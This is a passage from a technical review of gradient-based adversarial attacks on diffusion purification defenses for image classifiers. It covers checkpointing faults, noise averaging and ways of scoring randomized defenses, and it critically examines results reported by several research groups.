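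*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this weakness. It maps how different purifiers alter a clean image. Blurring filters and JPEG compression change it little, while diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes. The identity is therefore a reasonable approximation for a filter but a poor one for a diffusion model.

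Their attack results mostly agree with this. They created attacks on a short diffusion purifier, allowing changes of up to 4/255, and tested them unchanged on other purifiers. The BPDA attacks caused errors on 77.6% of images purified with an averaging filter but only 15.8% of those purified with DiffPure. Attacks that used gradients through the short chain had rates of 94.2% and 63.6%. SSNI, also a diffusion purifier, is an exception, because the BPDA attacks succeeded against it 64.0% of the time.

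The response maps are also only indirect evidence, because BPDA needs an accurate derivative, not an output similar to the input. A purifier that brightened every pixel by 0.3 would change the image a lot, but its derivative would be exactly 1. A direct test would compare the identity gradient with the full gradient on the same image and noise.

### DiffAttack: saved states and intermediate losses

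Kang, Song and Li (2023) say their *DiffAttack* is the first attack on diffusion purification to use checkpointing. They save the images from both the noising and denoising processes, then recompute and backpropagate through one step at a time. In their CIFAR-10 test with batches of 16 images, direct backpropagation ran out of memory before the chain reached 30 steps. Their method used an almost constant amount of memory up to 1,000 steps, with a comparable running time.

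The second part of DiffAttack deals with vanishing and exploding gradients. If each of 100 steps shrinks the gradient by 5%, only 0.6% of its length remains at the input. If each step lengthens it by 5%, it grows 131-fold. Kang, Song and Li therefore add a loss at intermediate steps, so that some of the gradient has a shorter way back to the input. Let xₜ be the image at step t of the noising process and x′ₜ the image at the same step of the denoising process. The attacker maximizes

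L = L_class + λ · E[wₜ · d(xₜ, x′ₜ)]

where L_class is the usual classification loss, d is a distance, wₜ is a weight for step t, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The expectation is over random steps and noise. The second term pushes the denoised images away from their noisy counterparts, in the hope that the final image will also be a poor reconstruction. A classifier could provide a more direct loss at these steps, but it would have to be trained on noisy images at every noise level.

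This loss worked best when they spread it over steps from the whole chain. They also proved an inequality that links large deviations between the two processes to errors in the diffusion model's estimates. The bound includes a term that grows with the network's largest possible output, but the distance being bounded can never exceed 1, so the bound may be too loose to be informative for real images.

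DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% under the adjoint attack and 46.88% under DiffAttack. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255 and a ResNet-50 classifier, it was 40.93% and 28.13%, respectively. The adjoint method is not available for a version of the defense with discrete steps, where robust accuracy was 75.00% under BPDA and 54.69% under DiffAttack.

These comparisons change both the gradient and the loss, so they don't show how much the new loss contributes. Lee and Kim's surrogate attack reached 46.84% on DiffPure with an ordinary classification loss, which suggests that better gradients account for most of the improvement. PGD also uses only the sign of each gradient value, so a gradient that shrinks evenly to 0.6% of its length gives exactly the same update, unless its values become too small for the computer to represent. Shrinkage does harm when it affects some directions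 more than others or when rounding errors become large relative to the gradient.

The intermediate loss could backfire against DiffPAD, which looks for a patch where the restored image differs most from the input. A loss that rewards poor reconstruction would make the patch easier to find, so an attacker targeting the localization stage should reward accurate reconstruction of the patch instead.

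### Faults in checkpointed gradients

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the recomputed steps match the original ones and the software follows every path from the input to the loss. Kassis and colleagues examined earlier attacks on diffusion purification and found problems in every implementation. One problem was averaging over too few noise samples, and they list four others. They measured the resulting errors on single CIFAR-10 images, so the numbers below are illustrations and not typical values.

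**Mismatched time steps.** The widely used solver library torchsde converts the starting time into its own number format and repeatedly subtracts the step size. If the checkpointing code uses ordinary floating-point numbers, its times drift slightly from the solver's, and the network receives different times in the forward and backward passes. With DiffPure's usual 100 steps, the error in the gradient was as large as the correct gradient itself.

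A relative error of 100% does not establish Kassis and colleagues' conclusion that the faulty gradient was almost perpendicular to the correct one. For example, if the correct gradient is (3, 4), the gradient (0.003, 0.004) has a relative error of 99.9% but points in exactly the right direction, so PGD would make the same update. The perpendicular gradient (−4, 3) has a relative error of 141%. Judging the harm to an attack requires the angle between the gradients or the share of values with the correct sign.

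The gradient can be wrong if the second pass draws new noise instead of reusing the noise from the first. In a plain denoising step, new noise does no harm if the attacker has saved the latent before every step, because the noise is added at the end and doesn't affect the derivative. It does matter when the attacker saves only some of the latents, because the recomputed chain then passes through different images between them. It also matters when the noise enters a nonlinear part of the step, as in some guided defenses. The attacker can avoid both problems by recording the random numbers or their seeds and reusing them.

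Even without random numbers, GPU software may use a different algorithm for the same convolution in the second pass. Kassis and colleagues measured a relative error of only 0.007% from this, and it disappeared when they forced the software to run deterministically.

**Missing guidance paths.** In a guided defense, the attacked image influences every denoising step and not just the start of the chain. Let c be the guiding image, so that a step becomes xₜ₋₁ = fₜ(xₜ, c). The gradient with respect to c is a sum over all steps:

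∇L(c) = Σₜ (∂fₜ/∂c)ᵀ ∇L(xₜ₋₁)

Basic checkpointing code follows only the path from xₜ to xₜ₋₁ and leaves out this sum. Some defenses, including GDMP, compute the guidance as the gradient of a distance. Backpropagating through it requires second derivatives, which software does not track by default. When Kassis and colleagues left out the guidance paths for GDMP, the relative error exceeded 10,000, so the incomplete gradient was thousands of times longer than the correct one.

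**Faulty surrogates.** DiffHammer, a 2024 attack on diffusion purification, used a variant of Lee and Kim's method. Its code ran the chain forward in small steps and saved the images, but computed the derivatives as if the steps had been twice as large. A proper surrogate uses the same large steps in both directions. With DiffHammer's settings, the relative error was about 100%.

### What this means for DIFFender and DiffPAD

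Missing guidance paths are the most serious of these faults for patch defenses. DIFFender and DiffPAD both feed the input image into the chain at every step, DIFFender through extra input channels and DiffPAD through its corrections. If the starting noise is independent of the input, the patch can influence the chain only through these paths.

A two-step example shows the consequence. Let each step average the current value with the guiding value c:

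x₁ = 0.5 · x₂ + 0.5 · c
x₀ = 0.5 · x₁ + 0.5 · c = 0.25 · x₂ + 0.75 · c

The correct derivative with respect to c is 0.75. Code that only follows the chain from x₀ to x₂ returns 0, because x₂ is random noise. Code that includes guidance in the last step but not the first returns 0.5.

An attacker can mistake a coding error for a working defense, because both can produce a zero gradient through the chain. As the previous section showed, the gradient can really be zero if the mask fully covers the patch. DiffPAD's first generation is a good place to check for an error, because the small image that guides it contains the whole patch. If the gradient there is exactly zero, the code is almost certainly missing a gradient path.

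Unlike GDMP, DiffPAD and DIFFender don't require second derivatives. DiffPAD's corrections have a closed-form solution, and DIFFender's extra channels are ordinary network inputs, so first derivatives are enough for both.

Memory should be manageable for both defenses. At the assumed 5 GB per call, storing the activations of DIFFender's six localization calls takes 30 GB. This drops to about 5 GB if one first computes the difference map and the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the six predictions, then reruns the calls one at a time. The encoder that turns the image into a latent needs additional memory, and its derivative is also required because the attacker controls pixels, not latents.

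For DiffPAD, the saved states are full images. A 256 × 256 colour image takes 0.8 MB at four bytes per value, so the 20 states of DiffPAD's first generation take 16 MB.

### Checking a gradient

Kassis and colleagues check their code by testing whether every recomputed image exactly matches the one from the forward pass. This catches wrong time steps and noise that differs between the passes, but it cannot detect a missing guidance path. If the software uses the correct guiding image but doesn't record that the image depends on the patch, all the recomputed images will match even though the gradient is wrong.

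A finite-difference test covers this gap. One fixes all random numbers, picks a direction v in the space of patch pixels and a small distance h, and compares

[L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)] / 2h with ∇L(x) · v

If the first number is 0.012 and the second is 0.0118, the gradient is probably correct. If the second is 0, a path is missing. It is advisable to test several random directions and several values of h, because a very small h produces rounding errors and a large one steps outside the range where the loss is nearly linear.

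For a patch defense, the mask needs separate treatment because a hard threshold makes the loss discontinuous, and a straight-through estimator deliberately returns a substitute for the true derivative. One can test the restoration chain with the mask held fixed, then test the localization stage with a loss on the continuous difference map before thresholding.

### Results with repaired gradients

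With their repaired code, Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 and scored each image on a single random run of the defense. Robust accuracy was 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in a 2025 study by Yiming Liu and colleagues that also backpropagated through the full chain. They used only 10 updates but averaged each gradient over 128 noise samples.

The repairs matter less than this comparison suggests, because the exact gradient did no better by this measure than a good approximation. The same table lists 48.28% for Lee and Kim's surrogate and 46.88% for DiffAttack. With 256 test images, a difference of 0.23 points is less than one image, and each figure has a sampling error of about 3 points.

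Other comparisons give more support to the repairs. When Kassis and colleagues repeated Liu's set-up, which counts an attack as successful if the defence fails in any of 20 final runs, accuracy fell from 56.25% to 30.86%. Under majority voting, accuracy was 39.45% with exact gradients and 43.75% with the surrogate. That difference is only 11 of 256 images, though they regard it as unequivocal proof that exact gradients are better.

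These attacks used AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attack algorithms. Lee and Kim had found it much weaker than PGD against DiffPure, which kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD. The later AutoAttack result of 48.05% shows that it can do about as well as PGD here, at least with exact gradients and many more noise samples.

The largest drop in robust accuracy was for MimicDiffusion, a 2024 defense that generates a new image entirely from noise and uses the attacked image only as guidance. Its published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. According to Kassis and colleagues, the original tests had no meaningful gradients because the software did not compute the second derivatives that the guidance requires. After they added these derivatives, accuracy fell to 2.73%.

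The scoring rule also changed, which makes the drop look larger. The 2.73% figure comes from counting an image as broken if even one of 128 random runs gives a wrong label. Under majority voting, accuracy was 25.78%.

The majority-vote figure allows a rough estimate of what a single run would have shown. If the most common label is wrong, the correct label can account for at most half of the runs. Single-run accuracy on those attacked images therefore can't exceed

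0.2578 + 0.7422 × 0.5 ≈ 63%

This is still about 30 points below the published figure, so the scoring rule cannot explain the whole drop. The tests may also have used different images and different numbers of updates, but the result is consistent with the fault that Kassis and colleagues describe.

MimicDiffusion is the closest precedent for the inpainting stage of a patch defense, since both start from noise and use the input only as guidance. However, a patch defense is meant to remove the attacker's pixels from the guiding image first.

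### The theorem that attacks steer the diffusion model

Defenders of diffusion purification have argued that the model moves any input back towards natural images, so an attacker must find the few perturbations that survive. Kassis and colleagues dispute this with a theorem stating that an ordinary gradient attack changes the distribution of images the diffusion model produces in a way that makes errors more likely.

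Let ζ be one complete path through the denoising chain, ending in the image x₀. The attacker wants to increase the probability that the classifier gives a label other than the true label y:

Q(x) = ∫ Pr(not y | x₀) · p(ζ | x) dζ

The first factor depends only on the final image. The attacked image x appears only in the second factor, the probability of each path. Differentiating gives

∇Q(x) = ∫ Pr(not y | x₀) · ∇ₓ p(ζ | x) dζ

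In this form, the attack changes how likely each path is. Suppose the purifier turns a photograph of a cat into a clear image of a cat in 90% of runs and into a doglike image in 10%. The attacker can raise the doglike share to 60% without changing how the classifier responds to either image.

The proof then rewrites the same gradient as an average over the random numbers in the chain:

∇Q(x) = −E[∇ₓ C_y(x₀)]

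where C_y is the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label. This is the quantity that an attacker estimates by backpropagating through several random runs and averaging. An ordinary attack with correct gradients therefore already steers the diffusion model, and it needs no special loss to do so.

The proof assumes that all the functions are smooth enough for the derivative and the integral to be exchanged. It also assumes exact gradients and enough noise samples for a good average. The attack never changes the model's weights, although Kassis and colleagues describe it as adjusting them. They write the network's response to a particular input as if it came from a separate set of weights.

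The theorem shows what the gradient measures, but not how far an attacker can shift the output. A purifier that produced the same image for every input would satisfy both formulas with a gradient of zero. The experiments provide the evidence that DiffPure is easy to steer. Patch defenses also violate the smoothness assumption, because the mask has a hard threshold.

DiffPAD's first generation uses no mask, so the argument still applies there. An attacker with correct gradients could steer that generation towards restoring the patch faithfully, as the attack on localization from the previous section requires.

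### Are specialized attacks necessary?

Kassis and colleagues conclude from their theorem that the special features of DiffAttack and DiffHammer are unnecessary and can hinder an attack. DiffHammer assumes that only some random paths are vulnerable and is designed to ignore misleading gradients from the rest. The theorem implies that the attacker can change which paths are likely, so the division between the two groups is not fixed.

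Both attacks were rerun with repaired gradients. Under majority voting on CIFAR-10, DiffAttack and the plain attack each left DiffPure with 39.45% accuracy, while DiffHammer left it with 38.28%, a difference of three images. On ImageNet, the plain attack was clearly stronger than DiffAttack, leaving 32.81% accuracy compared with 42.21%.

In one of Kassis and colleagues' results, however, DiffHammer did better than the plain attack. When a single error in ten runs counted as success, DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 10.16%, while the plain attack reduced it to 17.19%. They attribute such differences to random variation, but this gap is 18 of 256 images, more than one would usually expect from chance. An attack that concentrates on vulnerable paths could plausibly do well when one bad path is enough.

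Simple attacks mostly did better in the transfer experiments by Wang and colleagues. Plain PGD with noise averaging and a three-step surrogate caused errors on 63.6% of images protected by DiffPure, compared with 60.0% for DiffAttack and 47.2% for DiffHammer. However, the plain attack was their own, and a perturbation that transfers well is not necessarily the strongest against a defense the attacker can access directly.

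A plain attack with a verified gradient is therefore a better first test of a patch defense than an attack with a specialized loss. A specialized loss is worth adding afterwards if it lowers accuracy further with the same gradient code and the same number of updates and noise samples.

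## Averaging over noise and scoring a random defense

A correct gradient applies to only one random run of the defense. Each run draws new noise, which changes the gradient and can change the mask and the final label. An attacker therefore has to average over many runs, and a tester has to decide how many wrong answers count as a failure. In tests by Kassis and colleagues, DiffPure's robust accuracy with the same classifier ranged from 17% to 72%, depending on the gradient and the scoring rule.

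### How many samples an average needs

EOT averages gradients over N runs. If a pixel's derivative has a standard deviation of s across runs, the average has a standard deviation of s/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

PGD uses only the sign of each derivative. Suppose a pixel's derivative has a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how often the average has the correct sign.

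| Samples per update | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign | 58% | 67% | 74% | 81% | 90% | 99% |

Going from 1 sample to 20 adds 23 percentage points. Adding another 108 samples gains less than that.

Each PGD update draws new noise, so errors partly cancel across updates, and the total number of runs matters as well as the number of samples per update. An attack with 200 updates and 20 samples per update makes 4,000 runs per image, while one with 10 updates and 128 samples per update makes 1,280.

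A tester can measure the noise by computing two independent averages for the same image and taking the cosine of the angle between them. Let μ be the true mean gradient and V the variance of a single run's gradient, summed over all pixels. For images with many pixels, the cosine is roughly

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + V/N)

If V is 100 times ‖μ‖², the cosine is about 0.17 with 20 samples and 0.5 with 100. An attack can still make progress over many updates when the cosine is low, but it is then worth trying more samples.

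The hard mask in a patch defense causes a different problem, because the gradient is zero in every run where the mask covers the whole patch. Suppose the mask is empty in 10% of runs and covers the patch in the rest. The chance that every gradient is zero is then 35% with ten samples and 1.5% with 40. One run with a nonzero gradient is enough for PGD in this case, because the zeros shrink the average without changing its signs.

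### When more samples stop helping

The usual test is to increase the number of samples until robust accuracy stops falling. When Nie and colleagues did this for DiffPure, accuracy levelled off at 5 samples for attacks with a per-pixel limit and at 20 for StAdv, which shifts pixels instead of changing their colours. They used 20 samples for most experiments.

Twenty samples was a reasonable number, but the attack was still weak. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, also used 20 samples, with 200 PGD updates and the full gradient from checkpointing. They measured DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 45.83%, compared with the 71.29% that Nie and colleagues had reported. A plateau shows that more samples no longer help a particular attack, but that attack may still have a faulty gradient or a bad step size.

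Li and colleagues then doubled the number of samples and the number of updates, one at a time. They repeated each test three times on 512 random images.

| Samples per update | Updates | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 45.83% ± 1.27 |
| 40 | 200 | 45.64% ± 1.14 |
| 20 | 400 | 46.16% ± 1.33 |

Doubling the samples lowered accuracy by 0.19 points, about one image, and doubling the updates raised it slightly. Both differences are well within the random variation between repetitions. This is good evidence that the attack had nearly converged, although the check could easily miss a real drop of about a point and didn't include doubling both settings together.

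Smaller attacks, with fewer updates or samples, often have not converged. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) mostly used 20 updates and 10 samples, which left DiffPure with 55.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With a single sample, accuracy was 69.04%. With 200 updates and 20 samples, it fell to 48.93%. On ImageNet, the same increase in attack strength lowered a purified classifier's accuracy from 46.92% to 35.31%. Researchers are tempted to stop early because stronger attacks are slow. The one on ImageNet took about seven days on eight GPUs for 1,024 images.

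*Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) proposes DiffAP, a purifier that relies on more random sampling, but its PGD tests average over only five samples. When a new defense adds randomness, each gradient gets noisier, so an attack with a small, fixed number of samples gets weaker even if the defense is no harder to fool.

### Robustness that comes from randomness

Nie and colleagues attributed DiffPure's robustness mainly to noise drowning out the perturbation, but Liu and colleagues argue that most of the robustness comes from the attacker not knowing which noise the defense will draw.

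Researchers tested two versions of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 by giving the attacker the random numbers the defense used. The first version adds noise to the input and again at every denoising step, while the second adds noise only to the input and then denoises deterministically. When the attacker knew only the input noise, the second version lost almost all its robustness, but the first kept a large part of it. The first version's robustness collapsed only when the attacker also knew the noise in the denoising steps.

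Drowning out the perturbation with noise does not seem to be enough, because the two versions did not both survive an attacker who knew only the input noise. Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion purifiers are poor at removing perturbations. They also plotted the loss around 128 images and found that it rose steeply in the direction of the attack with known noise, but much less along the averaged gradient. The best attack direction for one noise draw is therefore often mediocre for others.

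The remaining robustness is still real, because an attacker who can't predict the noise faces a harder problem. A gradient averaged over enough noise samples is the correct one for that problem. But the protection depends on the noise staying unpredictable. Developers often fix the random seed to make results reproducible, and doing so in a deployed system would make the attack easier.

Fixing the seed also helps test the attack code. It removes the need for averaging, so an attack on DIFFender's difference map, for example, should become much easier. If the attack still fails, the cause could be a faulty gradient, faulty optimization, or a localization stage that is hard to fool even when the noise is fixed.

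Liu and colleagues suggest strengthening purification by adding more randomness or by fine-tuning the diffusion model on attacked images. They call the fine-tuning Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT). ADDT raised DiffPure's accuracy from 55.96% to 62.11% under the smaller attack and from 48.93% to 55.76% under the larger one.

Kassis and colleagues compare their result for DiffPure with 62.11%, but in Liu and colleagues' table that figure is for the fine-tuned model. The improvement over the earlier attack on the original model is therefore smaller than Kassis and colleagues claim.

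### Can averaging cancel useful gradients?

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that averaging can fail even with unlimited samples. If some runs are vulnerable to one perturbation and the rest to a very different one, their gradients point in opposite directions. Following the average gradient can produce a perturbation that fools few runs of either kind. They call this the gradient dilemma.

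They prove that it occurs when the best perturbations for two groups of runs are far enough apart. A one-dimensional example that meets their condition has 60% of runs in group A and 40% in group B. Let r be the perturbation, and let the loss be the log-odds of an error, so a loss of 0 means a 50% chance of one:

L_A = 1 − (r − 1.5)² and L_B = 1 − (r + 1.5)²

The average loss is highest at r = 0.3, where the error rate is 39% for group A, 10% for group B and 27% overall. If the attacker ignores group B and chooses r = 1.5, the error rate rises to 73% for group A and falls to almost zero for group B. The overall rate rises to 44%.

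DiffHammer tries to find the largest group of runs that share a vulnerability. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Purify the current image ten times. For each run i, record the loss Lᵢ and its gradient gᵢ with respect to the purified image.
2. Find one change Δ to the purified images that would fool as many runs as possible, by maximizing Σᵢ σ(Lᵢ + Δᵀgᵢ). The function σ rises from 0 to 1.
3. Give each run the weight qᵢ = σ(Lᵢ + Δᵀgᵢ), so runs that Δ would not fool count for little.
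4. Add up the weighted gradients and backpropagate the sum through one representative denoising chain.
5. Combine the result with the previous gradient and update the attacked image.

The fourth step, gradient grafting, backpropagates through only one of the ten chains. Backpropagating through all ten lowered DiffPure's average accuracy by another 3.5 points but took about ten times as long. Replacing the chain's derivative with the identity raised accuracy by 27.4 points, so using one chain's real derivative makes the attack much stronger.

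On 512 CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure's accuracy averaged over ten runs was 52.73% under PGD and 42.54% under DiffHammer, which came close to its best result in only about 20 iterations. Two older techniques that make attacks transfer better between models, random input transformations and gradient smoothing, lowered accuracy to 45.64% and 45.04%, so an attack can get most of DiffHammer's improvement over PGD without selecting a group of runs.

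Kassis and colleagues reply that correct gradients make this selection unnecessary, citing their theorem about steering the diffusion model.

Part of the disagreement may come from what the attacker averages. The theorem uses the probability of an error, while many attacks average a loss. In the example above, the average loss has no slope at r = 0.3, but the average error probability still rises towards r = 1.5 because group B's error probability is already low at r = 0.3 and changes slowly. An attacker who follows the error probability from r = 0 reaches group A's optimum without sorting the runs. This won't always work, because the error probability can have several local peaks, but it is an easy alternative to test.

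The experiments are inconclusive. Under majority voting, DiffHammer and the plain attack did about equally well against DiffPure. Against GDMP, the guided purifier, the plain attack did better, lowering accuracy to 16.80% compared with 25.39% for DiffHammer. This makes sense because an attacker must fool about half of the runs to win a vote, and the largest vulnerable group may be smaller than that.

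The results are different when one error in ten runs counts as a successful attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues originally reported 31.05% for PGD and 22.66% for DiffHammer against DiffPure. (Kassis and colleagues' table lists the PGD figure as 36.91%, apparently because they swapped the entries for DiffPure and GDMP.) With repaired gradients, both figures fell by 12 to 14 points, so DiffHammer kept most of its lead. Against GDMP, its lead disappeared.

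A selective attack is therefore mainly worth adding when a single error counts as a failure.

### Three ways to score a random defense

Let pⱼ be the probability that one run of the defense mislabels attacked image j. Repeated runs on the same image are independent if each uses fresh noise. The single-run score is the average of 1 − pⱼ over all images. The worst-of-N score is the average of (1 − pⱼ)ᴺ, since all N runs must be correct. The majority-vote score is the average probability that the correct label is the most common one across the N runs.

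For an image with an error probability of 10%, the chance of at least one error in ten runs is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The chance of six or more errors is only about 0.015%. The table gives the same calculation for other error probabilities.

| Error probability per run | At least one error in ten | Six or more errors in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | below 0.001% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 0.015% |
| 30% | 97.2% | 4.7% |
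| 50% | 99.9% | 37.7% |
| 60% | above 99.9% | 63.3% |
| 80% | above 99.9% | 96.7% |

Voting suppresses occasional errors and amplifies frequent ones. The correct label can win even when six of ten votes are wrong, because the wrong votes may be split. With four votes for "stop sign", three for "kite" and three for "clock", the correct label, "stop sign", still wins. A targeted attack avoids this split by concentrating the wrong votes on one label.

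A single-run score can't predict the worst-of-ten or majority-vote score, because it doesn't show how errors are distributed over images. Suppose two defenses both score 90% on a single run. The first gives a wrong answer in 10% of runs on every image, so its worst-of-ten score is 35% and its majority-vote score is nearly 100%. The second always fails on a tenth of the images and never on the others, so it scores 90% on all three measures. Real purifiers are somewhere in between. In Wang, Fu and colleagues' tests of three purifiers, 33% to 46% of images gave both correct and wrong answers over ten runs.

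Wang, Fu and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate for M attempts requires at least M runs per image. With N runs, a standard estimate is the probability that M of them, drawn at random without replacement, contain no error. For 2 errors in 20 runs and M = 10, this is (10/20) × (9/19) ≈ 24%. The simpler calculation, 0.9¹⁰, gives 35%, but this method is too optimistic on average.

#### Which score fits which system

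The single-run score suits a system that processes each image once and whose total harm grows with the number of errors, such as software that sorts a large photo archive.

Worst-of-N is appropriate when an attacker can retry and needs only one success. Wang, Fu and colleagues give the example of a login system that blocks the user after about ten attempts. Kassis and colleagues point out that a spam filter may have no such limit, so even ten runs can understate the risk. With a printed patch, every video frame is a new attempt, which matters if a gate opens after a single match.

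When an attacker can make repeated attempts, adding a randomized defense can leave a classifier less robust than it was without one. Wang, Fu and colleagues placed DiffPure in front of a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, which had 60.0% robust accuracy on its own. With DiffPure, robust accuracy averaged over runs was 52% to 54%, depending on the attack, and the worst-of-ten score was 35% to 36%.

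The majority-vote score applies only if the deployed system votes. At DiffPAD's published speed of 2.45 seconds, ten runs would take about 25 seconds per image if run one after another on one GPU. An attacker can also retry against a voting system. If each run has a 10% chance of error, a single attempt against a ten-run vote has about a 0.015% chance of success, and 100 attempts raise the chance of at least one success to about 1.5%.

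#### Testing the final image again

DiffHammer and the attack by Kassis and colleagues both check several runs of the defense after every update, and either stop at the first success or keep the best result. This saves time, but it gives the attack many chances to succeed by luck. Suppose an attack makes no progress and the probability of an error stays at 1% per run. One check of ten runs finds an error 9.6% of the time, but 100 such checks almost always find at least one.

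Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that fresh noise at each check prevents information from leaking between the attack and the evaluation, but this holds only for a single check. Choosing the best of many checks still favours the attack, so the published worst-of-ten scores can be lower than those from submitting the final image ten times. The same selection can lower majority-vote scores if the vote that stops the attack is also used for the score. A fair score comes from choosing the final image first and then testing it on new runs.

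### DiffPure and GDMP over repeated runs

Kassis and colleagues used AutoAttack on 256 images from each dataset, with up to 100 iterations. On CIFAR-10, each pixel value could change by up to 8/255, and they averaged gradients over ten samples and scored the defense over ten runs. On ImageNet, the limit was 4/255, and they used 16 samples for the gradient and eight runs for the score.

| Dataset and classifier | Defense | Gradient | Worst-of-N | Majority vote |
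|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| | DiffPure | Full | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| | GDMP | BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| | GDMP | Full | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | DiffPure | Full | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | DiffPure | Full | 21.09% | 32.81% |
| | GDMP | Full | 20.70% | 32.83% |

Replacing BPDA with the full gradient lowers DiffPure's majority-vote score on CIFAR-10 by 33 points but its worst-of-ten score by only 16. A weak attack often causes a few errors in ten runs, which is enough to lower the worst-of-ten score but not the majority-vote score. A poor gradient therefore inflates the majority-vote score more. A tester using BPDA and majority voting would conclude that DiffPure withstands 72% of the attacks, almost twice the share it withstands with the full gradient under the same voting rule.

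Against an attack that uses the full gradient, majority voting raises DiffPure's score by 22 points on CIFAR-10 and by 12 to 18 points on ImageNet. But without an attack, voting gives 91.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 77% on ImageNet, so the attack still eliminates most of the correct answers.

### A smooth attack that defeats voting

Most attacks change neighbouring pixels independently, which produces high-frequency patterns that random noise can easily hide. Kassis and colleagues reasoned that smoother changes spread over many pixels should survive more of the runs, so they adapted UnMarker, an attack that removes watermarks from images.

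Their low-frequency attack first adds a perturbation δ to the image, then passes the result through a series of smoothing filters. An ordinary blur treats every pixel alike. These filters learn separate weights for each pixel, so they can change areas where the difference is hard to see and largely preserve others. Writing F for the whole series, the attacker minimizes

loss(F(x + δ)) + c · max(LPIPS(x, F(x + δ)) − 0.05, 0)

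The first term is low when the defense gives a wrong label. The second adds a penalty, with weight c, when LPIPS exceeds 0.05. LPIPS is a perceptual distance similar to the feature loss in DIFFender's prompt tuning. Kassis and colleagues discard any result whose LPIPS remains above 0.05.

Under majority voting, this attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 0% on all three ImageNet classifiers and to 2.73% and 3.13% on two CIFAR-10 classifiers. GDMP's accuracy was at most 0.39%. The CIFAR-10 tests used 128 noise samples for the gradient and 128 votes per image, because more votes make the defense stronger. Training the CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial examples didn't help, and DiffPure's accuracy with that classifier was 0.78%.

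These results show that voting over many runs doesn't guarantee robustness. The drop from 39.45% to 3.13% doesn't measure the benefit of smoothness alone, though, because the two attacks have different budgets. The perceptual limit replaces the per-pixel limit, so individual pixels can change by more than 8/255. Kassis and colleagues take the 0.05 threshold from earlier work and say it ensures that people won't notice the changes. They also provide example images.

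A patch attacker has no per-pixel or perceptual limit inside the patch, so smooth patterns are an obvious option. They might survive both random noise and DiffPAD's fourfold shrinking, which would leave little restoration error for DiffPAD to detect. This is a hypothesis, since Kassis and colleagues did not test patch defenses, but it would be easy to test by adding a smoothness penalty to an existing patch attack.

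### The case for better purifiers and more noise

Some improvements to purifiers hold up under fairly strong attacks. ADBM, Li and colleagues' own defense, fine-tunes a diffusion model to turn a noised attacked image back into the clean one. Under their attack with 200 updates and 20 samples, it kept 47.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, versus 42.2% for DiffPure with the same fast sampler. The gain averaged 4.4 points across three kinds of perturbation limit.

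Li and colleagues also tested attackers who could only query the defended model or transfer attacks from an undefended one. Under these attacks on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, ADBM averaged 93.21% accuracy and DiffPure 92.20%, both close to their accuracy without an attack. This suggests that purification helps against attackers who don't have the model. However, random answers also make gradient-free searches harder, and a search with more queries or repeated measurements could do better.

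Li and colleagues' tests also provide some direct evidence that noise improves robustness. With 100 denoising steps, DiffPure had 45.83% robust accuracy when it added fresh noise at each step and 41.21% when it did not. The added noise lowered clean accuracy from 93.50% to 90.49%.

Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, argue for much more noise than earlier purifiers used. Ordinarily, heavy noise would erase the object. Their Noise-Amplified Diffusion Defense (NADD) prevents this by pulling each early denoising step towards a target near the input. The target is the input plus a random vector whose length lies within a set range:

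target = x + r · v/‖v‖, with r between κ_min and κ_max

The lower limit is meant to keep the result from returning to the attacked image, and the upper limit to keep the object recognizable. The pull weakens during denoising and stops before the end. In an ablation where the pull never stopped, robust accuracy was close to zero because the model rebuilt the perturbation. NADD can also add fresh noise during denoising.

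Nguyen and colleagues tested NADD with three attacks: PGD with EOT, AutoAttack, and BPDA with EOT. PGD used 20 noise samples and, on CIFAR-10, 200 updates. They limited either the largest change to any pixel or the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. They could compute full gradients because NADD uses at most 38 time steps.

| Test of NADD, largest-change limit | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
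| CIFAR-10, PGD and EOT, WideResNet-70-16 | 60.01% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack, WideResNet-70-16 | 70.98% |
| CIFAR-10, BPDA and EOT, WideResNet-28-10 | 85.24% |
| ImageNet, AutoAttack | 44.23% |

The 60.01% is about 9 points above the 51.13% they list for DiffPure under PGD. The ImageNet result, which they call a new record, is less certain because it comes from AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with the same type of limit, NADD was 11 points more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD.

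The main results don't include worst-of-N or majority-vote scores, and Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks tailored to NADD for future work. They also don't check convergence as Li and colleagues do. This check is especially important for NADD because its robust accuracy rose in the ablation as they added noise. If the number of samples stayed at 20, some of that increase could reflect noisier gradients. Repeating the attack with 40, 80 and 160 samples would show how much of the increase remains. The gradient must also include the pull towards the input at every step.

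## Judging the published robustness figures

Recent studies of DiffPure report the number of updates, the number of noise samples and the scoring rule, so readers can judge whether the attack was strong enough. The DIFFender and DiffPAD papers leave out much of this information about their adaptive tests. Both groups used AdvP and LaVAN on an Inception-v3 classifier. The table summarizes what the main texts and DiffPAD's supplement disclose.

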